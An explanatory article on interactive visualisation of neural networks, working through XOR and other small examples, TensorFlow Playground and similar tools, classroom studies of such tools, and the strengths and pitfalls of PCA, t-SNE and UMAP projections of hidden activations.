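# Interactive visualisation of neural networks through whole datasets and weights

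## How a network turns one dataset into another

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might contain. A training program repeatedly adjusts the coefficients to reduce the network's errors on examples, so no engineer decides what any particular coefficient is for. Anyone with a copy of the network can print every number in it, but reading those numbers explains almost nothing about how the network works.

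Researchers have visualised those numbers for decades in the hope of doing better. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the resulting tools and found that people use them to understand a model's decisions, debug models, choose between models and teach. The familiar drawing shows a network processing one input. Interactive tools can also show what the network does to thousands of inputs together, or what its coefficients contribute regardless of the input, and they let the viewer change something and watch the result. All these visualisations show the same few arithmetic operations.

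### A layer, for one input and for many

A network consists of layers applied in sequence, and a layer consists of units, which many texts call neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a coefficient, the *weight* of that connection. It adds up the products, adds one more constant, its *bias*, and applies a fixed function f to the total. The result is the unit's *activation* for that input. With two incoming numbers,

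h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

and with more incoming numbers there are more terms of the same kind. The usual choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns a negative total into zero and leaves a positive one alone: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The last layer is the output layer, and those before it are hidden layers.

Now take a whole dataset. Stack the examples as the rows of a table X, with one column for each input number. Collect the layer's weights in a second table W, with one row for each input number and one column for each unit. The layer then becomes

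H = f(XW + b)

where each unit's bias goes to every entry in its column and f acts on each entry separately. *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, writes layers in this form. H has one row per example and one column per unit. So a layer takes in a dataset and returns a dataset with the same rows and new columns: row 17 still belongs to example 17, but different numbers now describe it.

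Each row of H contains the layer's activations for one example, and each column contains one unit's activations for every example in the dataset, called its *activation column*. The layer computes a unit's activation column by multiplying each column of X by the weight connecting that input to the unit, adding the scaled columns together, adding the bias to every entry and applying f. A connection in a network diagram therefore stands for one number multiplying an entire column, even when the diagram shows only a single value passing along the connection.

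### Four examples, worked in full

The smallest network worth drawing computes XOR, or "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* (2016) by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, solves it with two hidden units. All four weights into them are 1, and their biases are 0 and −1:

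h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

There are only four possible inputs, so the whole dataset fits in a small table.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | h₁ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first hidden unit counts the ones in the input. The second is zero unless the input contains two ones. The output layer subtracts the second unit twice from the first, which cancels the count in the last row.

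ReLU changes only one entry here, the −1 in the first row, but without ReLU the output column would be (2, 1, 1, 0) instead of (0, 1, 1, 0). Different weights would not help, because without a nonlinear f, (XW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂ equals X(W₁W₂) plus a constant, which is a single layer. Goodfellow and his co-authors show that the best such layer for XOR outputs 0.5 for every row.

Suppose a tool puts a slider on the coefficient −2, and the user drags it to −1. The output column becomes

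(0, 1, 1, 2) − (0, 0, 0, 1) = (0, 1, 1, 1)

and the network now computes ordinary "or". Only the last entry moved. Wherever the user drags the slider, only the last entry can move, since h₂ is zero on the other three rows. More generally, changing a weight by some amount adds that amount times the sending unit's activation column to the receiving unit's total. The receiving unit's own ReLU may then hide the change on rows where the total stays negative.

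Training needs a single number, the *loss*, that measures how wrong the outputs are. For XOR, the textbook uses the average squared difference between output and target. The loss is 0 when the coefficient is −2 and 0.25 when it is −1, which gives the "or" network. The network that outputs 0.5 everywhere also has a loss of 0.25, although it gets no row right and the "or" network gets three right. A chart of loss during training, which Hohman and colleagues describe as a staple of these tools, would show the same value for both networks even though their output columns are very different.

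Training is a slow, automatic version of the slider. The program computes how steeply the loss rises or falls as each weight changes, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. With the slider at −1 and all else fixed, the slope is 0.5. Subtracting the slope from the coefficient gives −1.5 and lowers the loss to 0.0625, and the next step takes the coefficient to −1.75. A real training run adjusts all the weights together, usually using a small batch of examples for each step.

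### What training leaves behind

Weights of 1 and −2 are a textbook courtesy. Goodfellow and his co-authors warn that gradient training would usually not find anything so clean, and *Feedforward Neural Networks*, a chapter of an artificial intelligence textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, shows what it finds instead. The task is "if x then y else z", with three true-or-false inputs, two hidden units, and a final function called a sigmoid that squashes the output to between 0 and 1. By hand, the solution is easy to read: one unit detects "x and y", the other detects "z and not x", and either one makes the output true. One training run, after 10,000 passes through the data, produced this:

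h₁ = ReLU(2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74)
h₂ = ReLU(3.62x + 4.01y + 0.228z − 3.84)
output = sigmoid(−4.42h₁ + 6.64h₂ + 4.95)

The network's worst error is about 1%. Poole and Mackworth present it as hard to explain despite its small size. That seems fair from the equations alone, but working out the activation columns makes it easier to explain.

| x, y, z | Target | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
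| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2.74 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 2.74 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 5.21 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 2.47 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5.21 | 3.79 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2.47 | 4.02 | 1.00 |

When both hidden units are zero, the output is 0.99, so the default answer is "true". The first unit pushes the answer towards false and is off only in the two rows where x is false and z is true. The second unit is large only where x and y are both true, and there it outweighs the first. This algorithm works, but it differs from the hand-built solution.

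This is visible in a table of eight rows and two columns, and the eight rows cover every possible input. The same chapter then covers a network for recognising handwritten digits, with 784 input pixels, 512 hidden units and 60,000 training images. Its first layer has about 400,000 weights, and the table of hidden activations over the training set has more than 30 million entries, too many for anyone to read.

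### Two ways to read a weight matrix

A unit's incoming weights, which form one column of W, determine where in the input space the unit is active. Setting the unit's total to zero gives the equation of a straight line, which for h₂ in the XOR network is x₁ + x₂ = 1. On one side of the line the unit outputs zero, and on the other its activation grows in proportion to the distance from the line, faster if the weights are larger. The points (0, 1) and (1, 0) lie on the line and (1, 1) lies beyond it, so the activation column is (0, 0, 0, 1). With three inputs the line becomes a plane, and with 784 it becomes a hyperplane, which can't be pictured but has the same form of equation.

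Bayeswatch's *GINN* interactively draws these dividing lines, each marking where a unit switches from inactive to active. Its networks have three layers of 16 units and take points on a flat image as inputs. First-layer lines are straight, but a later layer's line can bend where it crosses an earlier layer's line, because its unit receives values that ReLU has already clipped.

Outgoing weights form a row of W, and they describe what happens next. Each incoming number multiplies its own row, and the layer adds the results together. In the XOR network, x₁ has the outgoing weights (1, 1), one for each hidden unit, and so does x₂. For the input (1, 1) the hidden layer's totals are therefore

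(1, 1) + (1, 1) + (0, −1) = (2, 1)

where the last term on the left holds the biases. The same goes for a hidden unit and the layer after it: the unit adds an arrow with a fixed direction, and its activation sets the arrow's length.

Both readings use the same matrix, so they contain the same information. Many textbooks use Wx for a single input, which swaps the rows and columns of the weight matrix. A heat map of the matrix is therefore easy to misread if its axes have no labels.

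### The transformer

Large language models use a design called the transformer. The model first splits text into *tokens*, each a word or a piece of one, and looks up a list of numbers for each token, which starts that token's *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel between layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original list and everything the earlier layers have added. Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Each attention layer has several *heads* that work in parallel to move information from one token's stream to another's, while MLP layers apply the arithmetic above to each token separately. A last matrix turns the final stream into a score for every possible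 next token.

A table of a transformer's activations normally has one row per token, and attention is the only step in which rows affect each other. A single column of the residual stream need not mean anything because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the stream's coordinates and adjust the surrounding matrices to match without changing the model's behaviour. MLP neurons cannot be rotated this way, because f acts on each one separately, but even they often respond to several unrelated concepts (a result of *superposition*), so many tools show learned *features* instead.

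### What a tool can show and what a user can change

Hohman and colleagues list a network's learned weights, its activations for one input and its activations for groups of inputs as separate things to visualise. A *single-input view* follows one row through the layers to show what the network computed for that example. A *dataset view* draws many rows at once to show which examples a unit is active on and how they differ from the rest. A *weight view* draws the coefficients to show what feeds into a unit and what that unit feeds.

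The XOR network shows how each view can mislead. On the input (1, 1), a single-input view shows h₂ = 1, which fits both a unit that detects two ones and a unit that is always 1. The activation column distinguishes the two, but only if the dataset contains (1, 1). Without that row, the column is all zeros and the unit looks useless. Weights can mislead because their sizes depend on scaling. If the weights into h₂ and its bias are doubled, its activation column becomes (0, 0, 0, 2), and an outgoing weight of −1 has the same effect as −2 did before. A thick line in a weight diagram is therefore weak evidence that a connection matters. *Visualizing Weights*, an article in the online journal *Distill*, says that every activation and weight is easy to observe, and the hard part is working out what the values represent.

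Interaction helps because it lets a viewer test a guess. Dimara and Perin, in *What is Interaction for Data Visualization?*, reviewed 59 papers and found no agreed definition of interaction, but two elements recurred. The user acts with a purpose related to the data, and the system responds immediately. A display of a neural network is interactive in a useful sense when someone can select a unit, a connection or a set of examples, change something, and see the consequences at once. TensorFlow Playground, a small network that trains in a web page, works this way.

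*NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) trains a small network in view of the user, who chooses its structure and learning rate and watches the activations, the weight updates and each neuron's equation change. In a study with 31 participants, it earned a better usability score than six established tools, and over 70% said it substantially increased their sense that training was transparent. Both results reflect how the tool felt to use. Whether it helps people understand networks better is a separate question, and harder to measure.

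The crudest change a user can make is *ablation*, which replaces a unit's activation with a constant to see what the network can no longer do. Zero ablation uses zero, and mean ablation uses the unit's average activation over a dataset. In the XOR network, switching between the two reverses the result.

| Unit ablated | Constant | Output column | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 | (0, 0, 0, −2) | 1.5 |
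| h₂ | 0 | (0, 1, 1, 2) | 1.0 |
| h₁ | 1 (its mean) | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 0.5 |
| h₂ | 0.25 (its mean) | (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5) | 0.75 |

h₁ looks more important than h₂ under zero ablation, but less important under mean ablation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability methods, cautions that zero ablation often gives noisy results, because setting a component to zero can cause disruptions that never occur when the model runs normally.

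Another problem is that removing almost anything does some damage. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) therefore compared each ablation with a control in which they removed a random set of components of the same number and type. They studied *circuits*, small sets of components thought to carry out one task, in five language models on six tasks. For most tasks, removing a circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks hurt accuracy more than removing the control set. But removing the circuits for other tasks hurt accuracy nearly as much. Removing the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more under one method of finding circuits, and 5.4 more under another. The components therefore mattered, but mostly not to one task in particular.

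## Drawing every neuron's response in a small network

Four rows showed everything the XOR network does. When a network's two inputs can take any value within a range, no table can cover every case, but a fine grid of points comes close and is easy to draw as a square picture. TensorFlow Playground draws such a picture for every unit while its small network trains. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) presents it as a way for beginners to get a feel for neural networks without writing code. Playground began at Google, but Google's *About TensorFlow Playground* describes it as an open-source project that the company does not support.

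### From a grid of points to a heatmap

The inputs are two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, so every possible input is a point in a square. Playground covers the square with a grid and runs each grid point through the network, treating the grid as a dataset. This gives every unit an activation column with one entry per grid point. Playground then plots each entry at its grid point, in blue if it is positive and orange if it is negative, with stronger colours for values further from zero. This produces a *heatmap* for each unit, which is shown inside the unit's box in the network diagram.

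Each curve between boxes represents a weight, with its width showing the weight's size and its colour showing the sign. A large heatmap on the right shows the output unit's response, with the data drawn over it as small circles. Hovering over any other unit shows that unit's heatmap there instead, so the viewer can compare it with the data.

Smilkov and colleagues illustrate the display with a network that separates points near the centre of the square from points further out. Four hidden units can do a rough version of that job:

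h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(−x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₂), h₄ = ReLU(−x₂)
y = 0.5 − h₁ − h₂ − h₃ − h₄

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| −0.4, 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1.5 |

Each hidden unit's heatmap is blank on one side of a straight line through the centre, and its colour deepens steadily on the other. The output is positive only inside a diamond around the centre, where the four activations add up to less than 0.5. Units facing in more directions would give the shape more sides and bring it closer to a circle. Playground's networks get their weights from training, but Smilkov and colleagues report the same progression in many of them: the first hidden layer divides the square along straight lines, and later layers combine those divisions into curved regions.

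### Changing the network

Users can pick one of four artificial datasets and add noise to it. They can also change the number of layers and units, the activation function f, the batch size, and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They can add regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The heatmaps, the curves and a chart of the loss update during training. On the tool's own page, TensorFlow's *Tinker With a Neural Network Right Here in Your Browser*, users can also click a connection to edit its weight. This can change the heatmaps of the receiving unit and any later units, but not those of earlier units.

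Users can add inputs computed from the first two, such as x₁² and x₁x₂. With x₁² and x₂², the network needs no hidden units to classify the circle dataset, because 0.25 − x₁² − x₂² is positive inside a circle of radius 0.5 and negative outside it. Smilkov and colleagues recommend this for showing students that a linear classifier can solve a nonlinear problem if it is given nonlinear inputs.

The heatmaps can also reveal that a network has more units than it needs. In one oversized network shown in the paper, several units in the first hidden layer have already more or less learned to classify the data. The paper adds that many other units in such networks have little effect on the result. A heatmap alone can't establish this, because a unit whose heatmap looks dull may still correct an error somewhere. But the user can check by setting the unit's outgoing weights to zero (a zero ablation)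 and watching the output.

Failed training can look two different ways. Smilkov and colleagues write that in unsuccessful networks the weights often shrink to zero and complexity doesn't grow from layer to layer. Their example of a network trained at the maximum learning rate instead has thick connections and harsh, high-contrast heatmaps. Overshooting would produce such thick connections. When training adjusted the XOR network's last coefficient by one times the slope, each step halved its distance from the best value, −2. At five times the slope, each step would jump past −2 and end up 1.5 times as far away on the other side, so the coefficient would swing more and more widely.

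### Where there are no data

Playground's heatmaps are computed from the weights and the grid, so the training data affect them only by shaping the weights. Each heatmap shows how a unit would respond to every input on the grid, including inputs unlike anything in the training data.

This makes it easy to read too much into the coloured background. TensorFlow describes the strength of the colour as the network's confidence in its prediction. Suppose the diamond network was trained on a cluster within 0.3 of the centre and a ring between 0.6 and 0.8 from it. On the ring, the output ranges from −0.1 to about −0.63. In the corner (1, 1), the output is −1.5, the deepest orange in the picture, so by TensorFlow's description the network is most confident far from any of its training data.

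We can add a fifth hidden unit, h₅ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.2), with an outgoing weight of 3. No point in the cluster or the ring has x₁ + x₂ above 1.14, so h₅ is zero on the whole training set, and the outputs and loss there don't change. In the corner, though, h₅ is 0.8 and the output rises from −1.5 to 0.9, which turns that patch of background from orange to blue.

Training would not correct this. Since h₅ is off for every example, small changes to its weights do not change the loss, so without regularisation the weights would stay the same. Test data from the same cluster and ring would not reveal the difference either. The circles in the large panel help readers avoid this mistake by showing where the data lie, but the small heatmaps inside the hidden units have no circles.

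### Lines and surfaces

GINN, the tool that draws a line where each ReLU unit switches on, avoids the problem because Bayeswatch trained its network to reproduce a black-and-white picture of a bottle. The input is a pixel's position, and the output is the probability that the pixel is white. Every pixel is a training example, so no region is empty, and a viewer can compare the network's picture with the original everywhere.

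A line takes up less room than a heatmap. GINN can draw the lines for all 48 hidden units over one image, with blue for the first layer, red for the second and green for the third, and replay how they moved during training. But a line doesn't show how strongly a unit responds once it is on.

Training took more than a million steps. The lines mostly slid sideways early on and turned only later. Changing the bias shifts a first-layer line without changing its slope, which the weights set, so Bayeswatch concluded that the biases adapt first. By the end, the lines tended to bend or cross at the corners of the bottle. Two third-layer units that started out different finished with nearly the same line, and Bayeswatch called them copycats. The units may be less alike than their lines, since two units can switch on in the same place but respond by different amounts.

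One of the four training runs failed to reproduce a diamond in the middle of the bottle. Bayeswatch suggested that the early layers had not learned the picture's left-right symmetry, or that an unlucky start had limited the later layers. The cause remained unclear even though every unit's line was visible throughout training.

*Exploring Neural Networks Visually in the Browser* describes Primozic's browser sandbox, which shows the size of each neuron's response. Networks in the sandbox learn a function that maps two numbers between 0 and 1 to a third, and a 3D plot shows the network's output as a surface alongside the target. Primozic used only two inputs so that a single plot could show the entire input range. Clicking a neuron opens a plot of its response.

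In a network with four hidden layers, each half the size of the one before, the first-layer responses were plain ramps. One second-layer unit was active mainly on an island in the middle of the range. The third layer had responses with holes and sharper edges, and the fourth had some that resembled parts of the target. Primozic also found that hidden layers of 24 and 12 units far outperformed a single layer of 128 on one complicated target. Counting biases, the two-layer network has 385 coefficients and the single-layer network has 513, so a larger number of coefficients can't be part of the explanation, as Primozic thought it might be. The response plots suggest instead that the two-layer network did better because later units can build on shapes made by earlier ones.

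Some of the plots are entirely grey. These belong to *dead* ReLU units, which output zero for every input in the range. Training cannot revive a dead unit in the first layer, but one in a later layer can recover if training changes the units that feed it, although Primozic writes that no amount of training will revive a dead unit. A grey plot is still stronger evidence that a unit is dead than an activation column of zeros, which even h₅ above has on its training data.

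### Why the method stops at about two inputs

With 100 steps along each axis, a grid over two inputs has 100² = 10,000 points, which a browser can run through a small network many times during training. A grid over d inputs has 100ᵈ points, which is a million for three inputs and 10²⁰ for ten. At a billion points per second, the ten-input grid would take more than 3,000 years.

A coarser grid doesn't help much. The digit-recognition network described earlier has 784 inputs, so even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶. Playground's extra inputs, such as x₁² and x₁x₂, don't add dimensions to the grid because they are computed from x₁ and x₂.

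The results would be hard to draw even if they could be computed instantly. With ten inputs, a tool could vary two and hold the rest fixed, but there are 45 possible pairs, and each pair's picture depends on the values chosen for the other eight inputs. Tools for larger networks therefore run a real dataset through the network instead of trying to cover all possible inputs. Showing all the dataset's examples together on a flat screen requires a projection.

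### Evidence from learners

Networks this small have little practical use, so the main reason to draw them is teaching. Other educational tools have followed Playground's design, including *Quantum Machine Learning Playground* (2025), which explains machine learning on quantum computers. Smilkov and colleagues offer anecdotal evidence of Playground's value. They report that onlookers laughed and gasped as a network failed to classify a spiral, and that people on Reddit competed to find settings that would succeed.

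Sharma and Rawassizadeh asked 31 graduate students who had already studied neural networks to compare NeuroViz with Playground and five other tools. Each student explored all seven in random order, spending about five to seven minutes on each, and then filled in questionnaires. On the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, NeuroViz averaged 80.97 and Playground 77.82, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

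NeuroViz scored significantly higher than four of the other five tools. The difference from the fifth would also have been significant if Sharma and Rawassizadeh had corrected for multiple comparisons only once, instead of adjusting both the p-values and the threshold. But when they asked which tool was most effective, 12 participants named Playground and 10 named NeuroViz. They also report that over 70% came to see training as more transparent, which is 19 of the 26 people who gave a clear answer. They did not test participants, and they leave learning outcomes to future work.

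*Diffusion Explainer* (2023) similarly reports that 44 of 56 participants preferred its interactive guide to an image generator over a blog post. The experiments that did test learning had mixed results, and they used tools other than Playground, so they apply to it only by analogy.

In *exploRNN* (2020), 37 students near the end of a deep learning course studied recurrent networks, which process sequences. Some were randomly assigned an interactive tool and the rest a text with the same information. The text group recalled facts better, scoring 80% against the interactive group's 63%. Both groups scored about 65% on comprehension, and the interactive group's ten-point lead in applying the ideas to new cases was not statistically significant. The interactive group rated the material as easier and liked it more. One possible explanation in the paper is an "illusion of knowing", in which a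 smooth guided experience leads learners to think they can stop studying.

The text group's advantage is less certain than it looks. The reported p-value of 0.028 matches a one-sided test, although the researchers had predicted the opposite result. A two-sided test on the same statistic gives about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Rențea, Migut and Krijthe (2025), in *Are Interactive Visualizations in Machine Learning Education Helping Students?*, isolated the effect of interaction more cleanly. They gave 40 first-year computing students the same written material, with either interactive graphics or still images taken from them, and tested everyone before and after. They measured each student's gain as the share of the available improvement that the student achieved:

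gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

One topic was principal component analysis, a way of summarising many columns of data in a few. The average gain was 0.53 with interactive graphics and 0.32 with still images (p = 0.003). The other topic was gradient descent, the training procedure that Playground animates. The gains there were 0.50 with interactive graphics and 0.49 with still images, although the interactive group had an extra graphic that Rențea and colleagues had left out of the static version because it made no sense without interaction. They suspect that interaction helps more with abstract topics, but acknowledge that one set of graphics may have been better made. The gradient descent result is more relevant to Playground, but with 20 students per group the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

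Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) report the most favourable result in *Transformer Explainer*. Their tool runs the small language model GPT-2 in a browser and shows how it processes text the user types in. They randomly assigned non-experts to the tool, a blog post or a video, then gave them a seven-question closed-book quiz. Among the 90 people in the analysis, those who used the tool did better than either other group (one-sided p = 0.021 for each comparison).

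This is evidence of learning, but it has two weaknesses. Cho and colleagues excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, partly for failing attention questions that differed between resources, so the remaining groups may not have been fully comparable. They had also added a step-by-step written guide to the tool after users of an earlier version asked for more help getting started, so it is hard to attribute the learning to interaction alone.

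Guidance mattered even more in *Learning to Think Like A Neuron in Middle School*, a study of 21 seventh graders. Touretzky, Gardner-McCune and colleagues considered Playground too complex for that age and built Neuron Sandbox, which shows a single unit that outputs 1 if its weighted total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. As in Playground, the thickness and colour of each connection show its weight. Students had to adjust the weights or the threshold until the unit gave the right answer in every case. In one example, a peanut butter and jelly sandwich required both ingredients.

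The graphics alone were not enough, and one boy said he had just been guessing. On the second day the teacher handed out a worksheet that broke the calculation into small steps and worked through the sandwich problem with the class. After that, 19 of the 21 students solved the next problem and 15 solved a harder one. Touretzky and colleagues had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from a second day of practice.

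## Following a dataset through the layers by projection

Each row of the table H holds one layer's activations for one example. If the layer has two units, each row is a pair of coordinates, and a tool can draw the dataset as a scatter plot. If the layer has 1,000 units, each example is a point with 1,000 coordinates, and the tool needs a rule, called a *projection*, for placing the points on a flat screen. The tool usually colours each point by the example's correct class, so a viewer can see which classes the layer separates and which it mixes. With one plot per layer, the viewer can follow the dataset through the network.

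A flat picture can't keep all the distances among points with 1,000 coordinates. Each projection keeps only some relationships, and a viewer who doesn't know which ones can misread the plot.

### What each projection keeps

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction in which the points have the greatest variance, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The first two directions become the axes of the plot. PCA is linear, meaning that each screen coordinate is a weighted sum of the activations. The projection can bring distant points together but can't increase the distance between points, so two points far apart in the plot are at least as far apart in the layer.

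A direction can have large variance without the network using it, as the XOR network shows. Its hidden layer turns the four inputs into the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). If a tool projects these points onto the first principal component alone, which runs along roughly (0.87, 0.48), it keeps 93% of the variance and puts the examples at 0, 0.87, 0.87 and 2.23. The two examples whose answer is 1 sit between the two whose answer is 0, so no single cut-off separates the classes. The output layer computes h₁ − 2h₂, a direction with only 7% of the variance and almost at right angles to the first component, so the projection loses nearly all the information the network uses.

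*t-SNE* (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) tries to keep neighbours together. For each point i, it divides one unit of similarity among all the other points, giving more to those nearby:

p(j given i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between points i and j in the layer. The width σᵢ depends on a setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours considered for each point. t-SNE averages the shares from i to j and from j to i, then computes similar shares from distances on the screen and moves the points step by step to make the two sets of shares match more closely. It heavily penalises separating true neighbours, while the exact distance between far-apart points hardly matters. The result also depends on where the points start.

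*UMAP* (uniform manifold approximation and projection) links each point to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default, then arranges the points by making linked points attract each other and points in general repel each other. It pulls neighbours together harder than t-SNE does, which makes its clusters tighter. The axes of a t-SNE or UMAP plot have no meaning of their own.

*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off on four datasets. It checked how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours remained nearest neighbours on the screen, and how well distances on the screen correlated with the original ones. t-SNE preserved neighbours best, while PCA and *multidimensional scaling* (MDS), which tries to reproduce all the distances at once, preserved distances best. On 485,900 paragraphs from Simple English Wikipedia,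 which a language model had turned into lists of 768 numbers, t-SNE and UMAP showed recognisable topics such as mathematics and video games. PCA showed a blur because its two axes captured only 6.6% of the variance.

### What t-SNE found in trained networks

Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017), ran 2,000 test images at a time through image classifiers and plotted the hidden layers' activations with t-SNE. They scored each plot by its neighbourhood hit, the average share of a point's six nearest neighbours in the plot that share its class. With ten classes, random placement would score about 10%.

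| Images | What the plot shows | Neighbourhood hit |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Raw pixels | 89% |
| Handwritten digits | Last hidden layer, untrained | 84% |
| Handwritten digits | Last hidden layer, trained | 98% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Last hidden layer, untrained | 21% |
| House numbers | First hidden layer, trained | 53% |
| House numbers | Last hidden layer, trained | 67% |

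Clear separation between classes in a plot doesn't necessarily come from training. For the handwritten digits, most of the separation was already in the pixels, and a network with random weights preserved most of it. For the house numbers, training contributed far more to the separation, and the classes became more distinct with depth. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, reached 85% on the house numbers and also classified them more accurately.

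In the plots of house numbers, each digit unexpectedly formed two clusters. Rauber and colleagues selected points, looked at the corresponding images, and found that one cluster held dark digits on light backgrounds and the other light digits on dark backgrounds. They guessed that the network was using some of its capacity to represent this irrelevant difference, so they converted the images to outlines, which look the same for both kinds of image. After retraining, the double clusters were gone. Accuracy rose from 77% by about 4 percentage points for the fully connected network, and from 94% by 0.65 points for the convolutional one.

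This is a good example of a plot leading to a testable idea, but the test doesn't isolate the cause. This is because converting images to outlines also removes colour and shading, and other researchers already knew that adjusting contrast could help on this dataset.

Movement is harder to draw, because running t-SNE separately on each stage of training may put the clusters in new places even when the data have barely changed. Rauber and colleagues found that starting each run from the previous layout is also misleading, since later layouts look better simply because they have had longer to settle. They therefore pooled the activations from six stages between epochs 0 and 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) into a single t-SNE run of 12,000 points, and joined each image's six positions into a trail. For the handwritten digits, the trails fan out from a dark tangle in the middle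 to separate groups at the edge.

On Utrecht University's web page for *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, the researchers say the trails for the digit 4 look worse than the others and recommend training on more 4s. That is reasonable to try, but they report no experiment testing it, and an untidy trail may come from t-SNE rather than the network.

The same method works on the columns of H. Rauber and colleagues computed the correlation r between two neurons' activation columns, used 1 − |r| as the distance between the neurons, and placed them with MDS. The neurons most useful for recognising an 8 were scattered across the plot before training and close together afterwards.

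### How much of the picture to believe

A t-SNE plot can show widely separated clusters when the data is barely clustered. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, trace this to the formula for p. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator by exp(−C/2σᵢ²). The factor cancels, so p and the set of possible plots stay the same.

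Suppose a layer holds two groups, with every distance inside a group equal to 1 and every distance between groups equal to 3. Adding 99 to the squared distances turns 1 into 10 and 3 into about 10.4. A common measure of separation, the silhouette score, compares a point's average distance to its own group, a, with its average distance to the nearest other group, b:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The measured strength of the clusters falls from 0.67 to 0.04, but the t-SNE plot does not change. Bergam and colleagues prove that any t-SNE plot with clear clusters could also have come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters. The order of distances between points stays the same, so the plot shows how the points are grouped but not how strongly.

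Clusters can also disappear from the plot. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points in two clusters, with 2,000 coordinates each, and added one point at their average. The added point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and t-SNE no longer showed two clusters, though PCA still did. UMAP reacted less to a single added point, but adding several changed its clusters considerably.

Repeating a projection can show whether it is stable, but a stable projection can still contain false patterns. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets and found that stability varied greatly. The number of visible clusters changed from run to run on a dataset of circles in three dimensions. Runs on a plain cloud of random points were almost identical, yet all showed dense and sparse patches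 that were only noise. Nylund and colleagues suggest adding a little noise to the data before each run and plotting each point's median position. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false patches and left the usual quality scores about the same.

People over-read these plots, or at least use them for the wrong tasks. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park et al., 2026) reviewed 136 papers that used projections for visual analysis. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31, often to compare the distances between clusters or their densities, which neither method preserves. About half the uses of PCA and MDS were also unsuitable, and about 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of projection. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts often use PCA to look for clusters, although t-SNE and UMAP are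 better for that. These reviews count mismatches between method and task, so they don't establish how many of the papers' conclusions were false.

Defenders of t-SNE and UMAP argue that users often only need to find neighbours and clusters. De Bodt and colleagues, who include one of UMAP's inventors, compare flat plots to microscopes. They have used such plots to find unexpected groups of retracted papers and mislabelled data, and they recommend testing any such discovery in the original data, never in the plot. Rauber and colleagues did roughly this with the house numbers. t-SNE was not given the brightness of the digits as a label, so it could not have sorted them by brightness unless images of similar brightness really were neighbours in the layer. But the gap between light and dark digits in the plot does not show how far apart they are in the layer.

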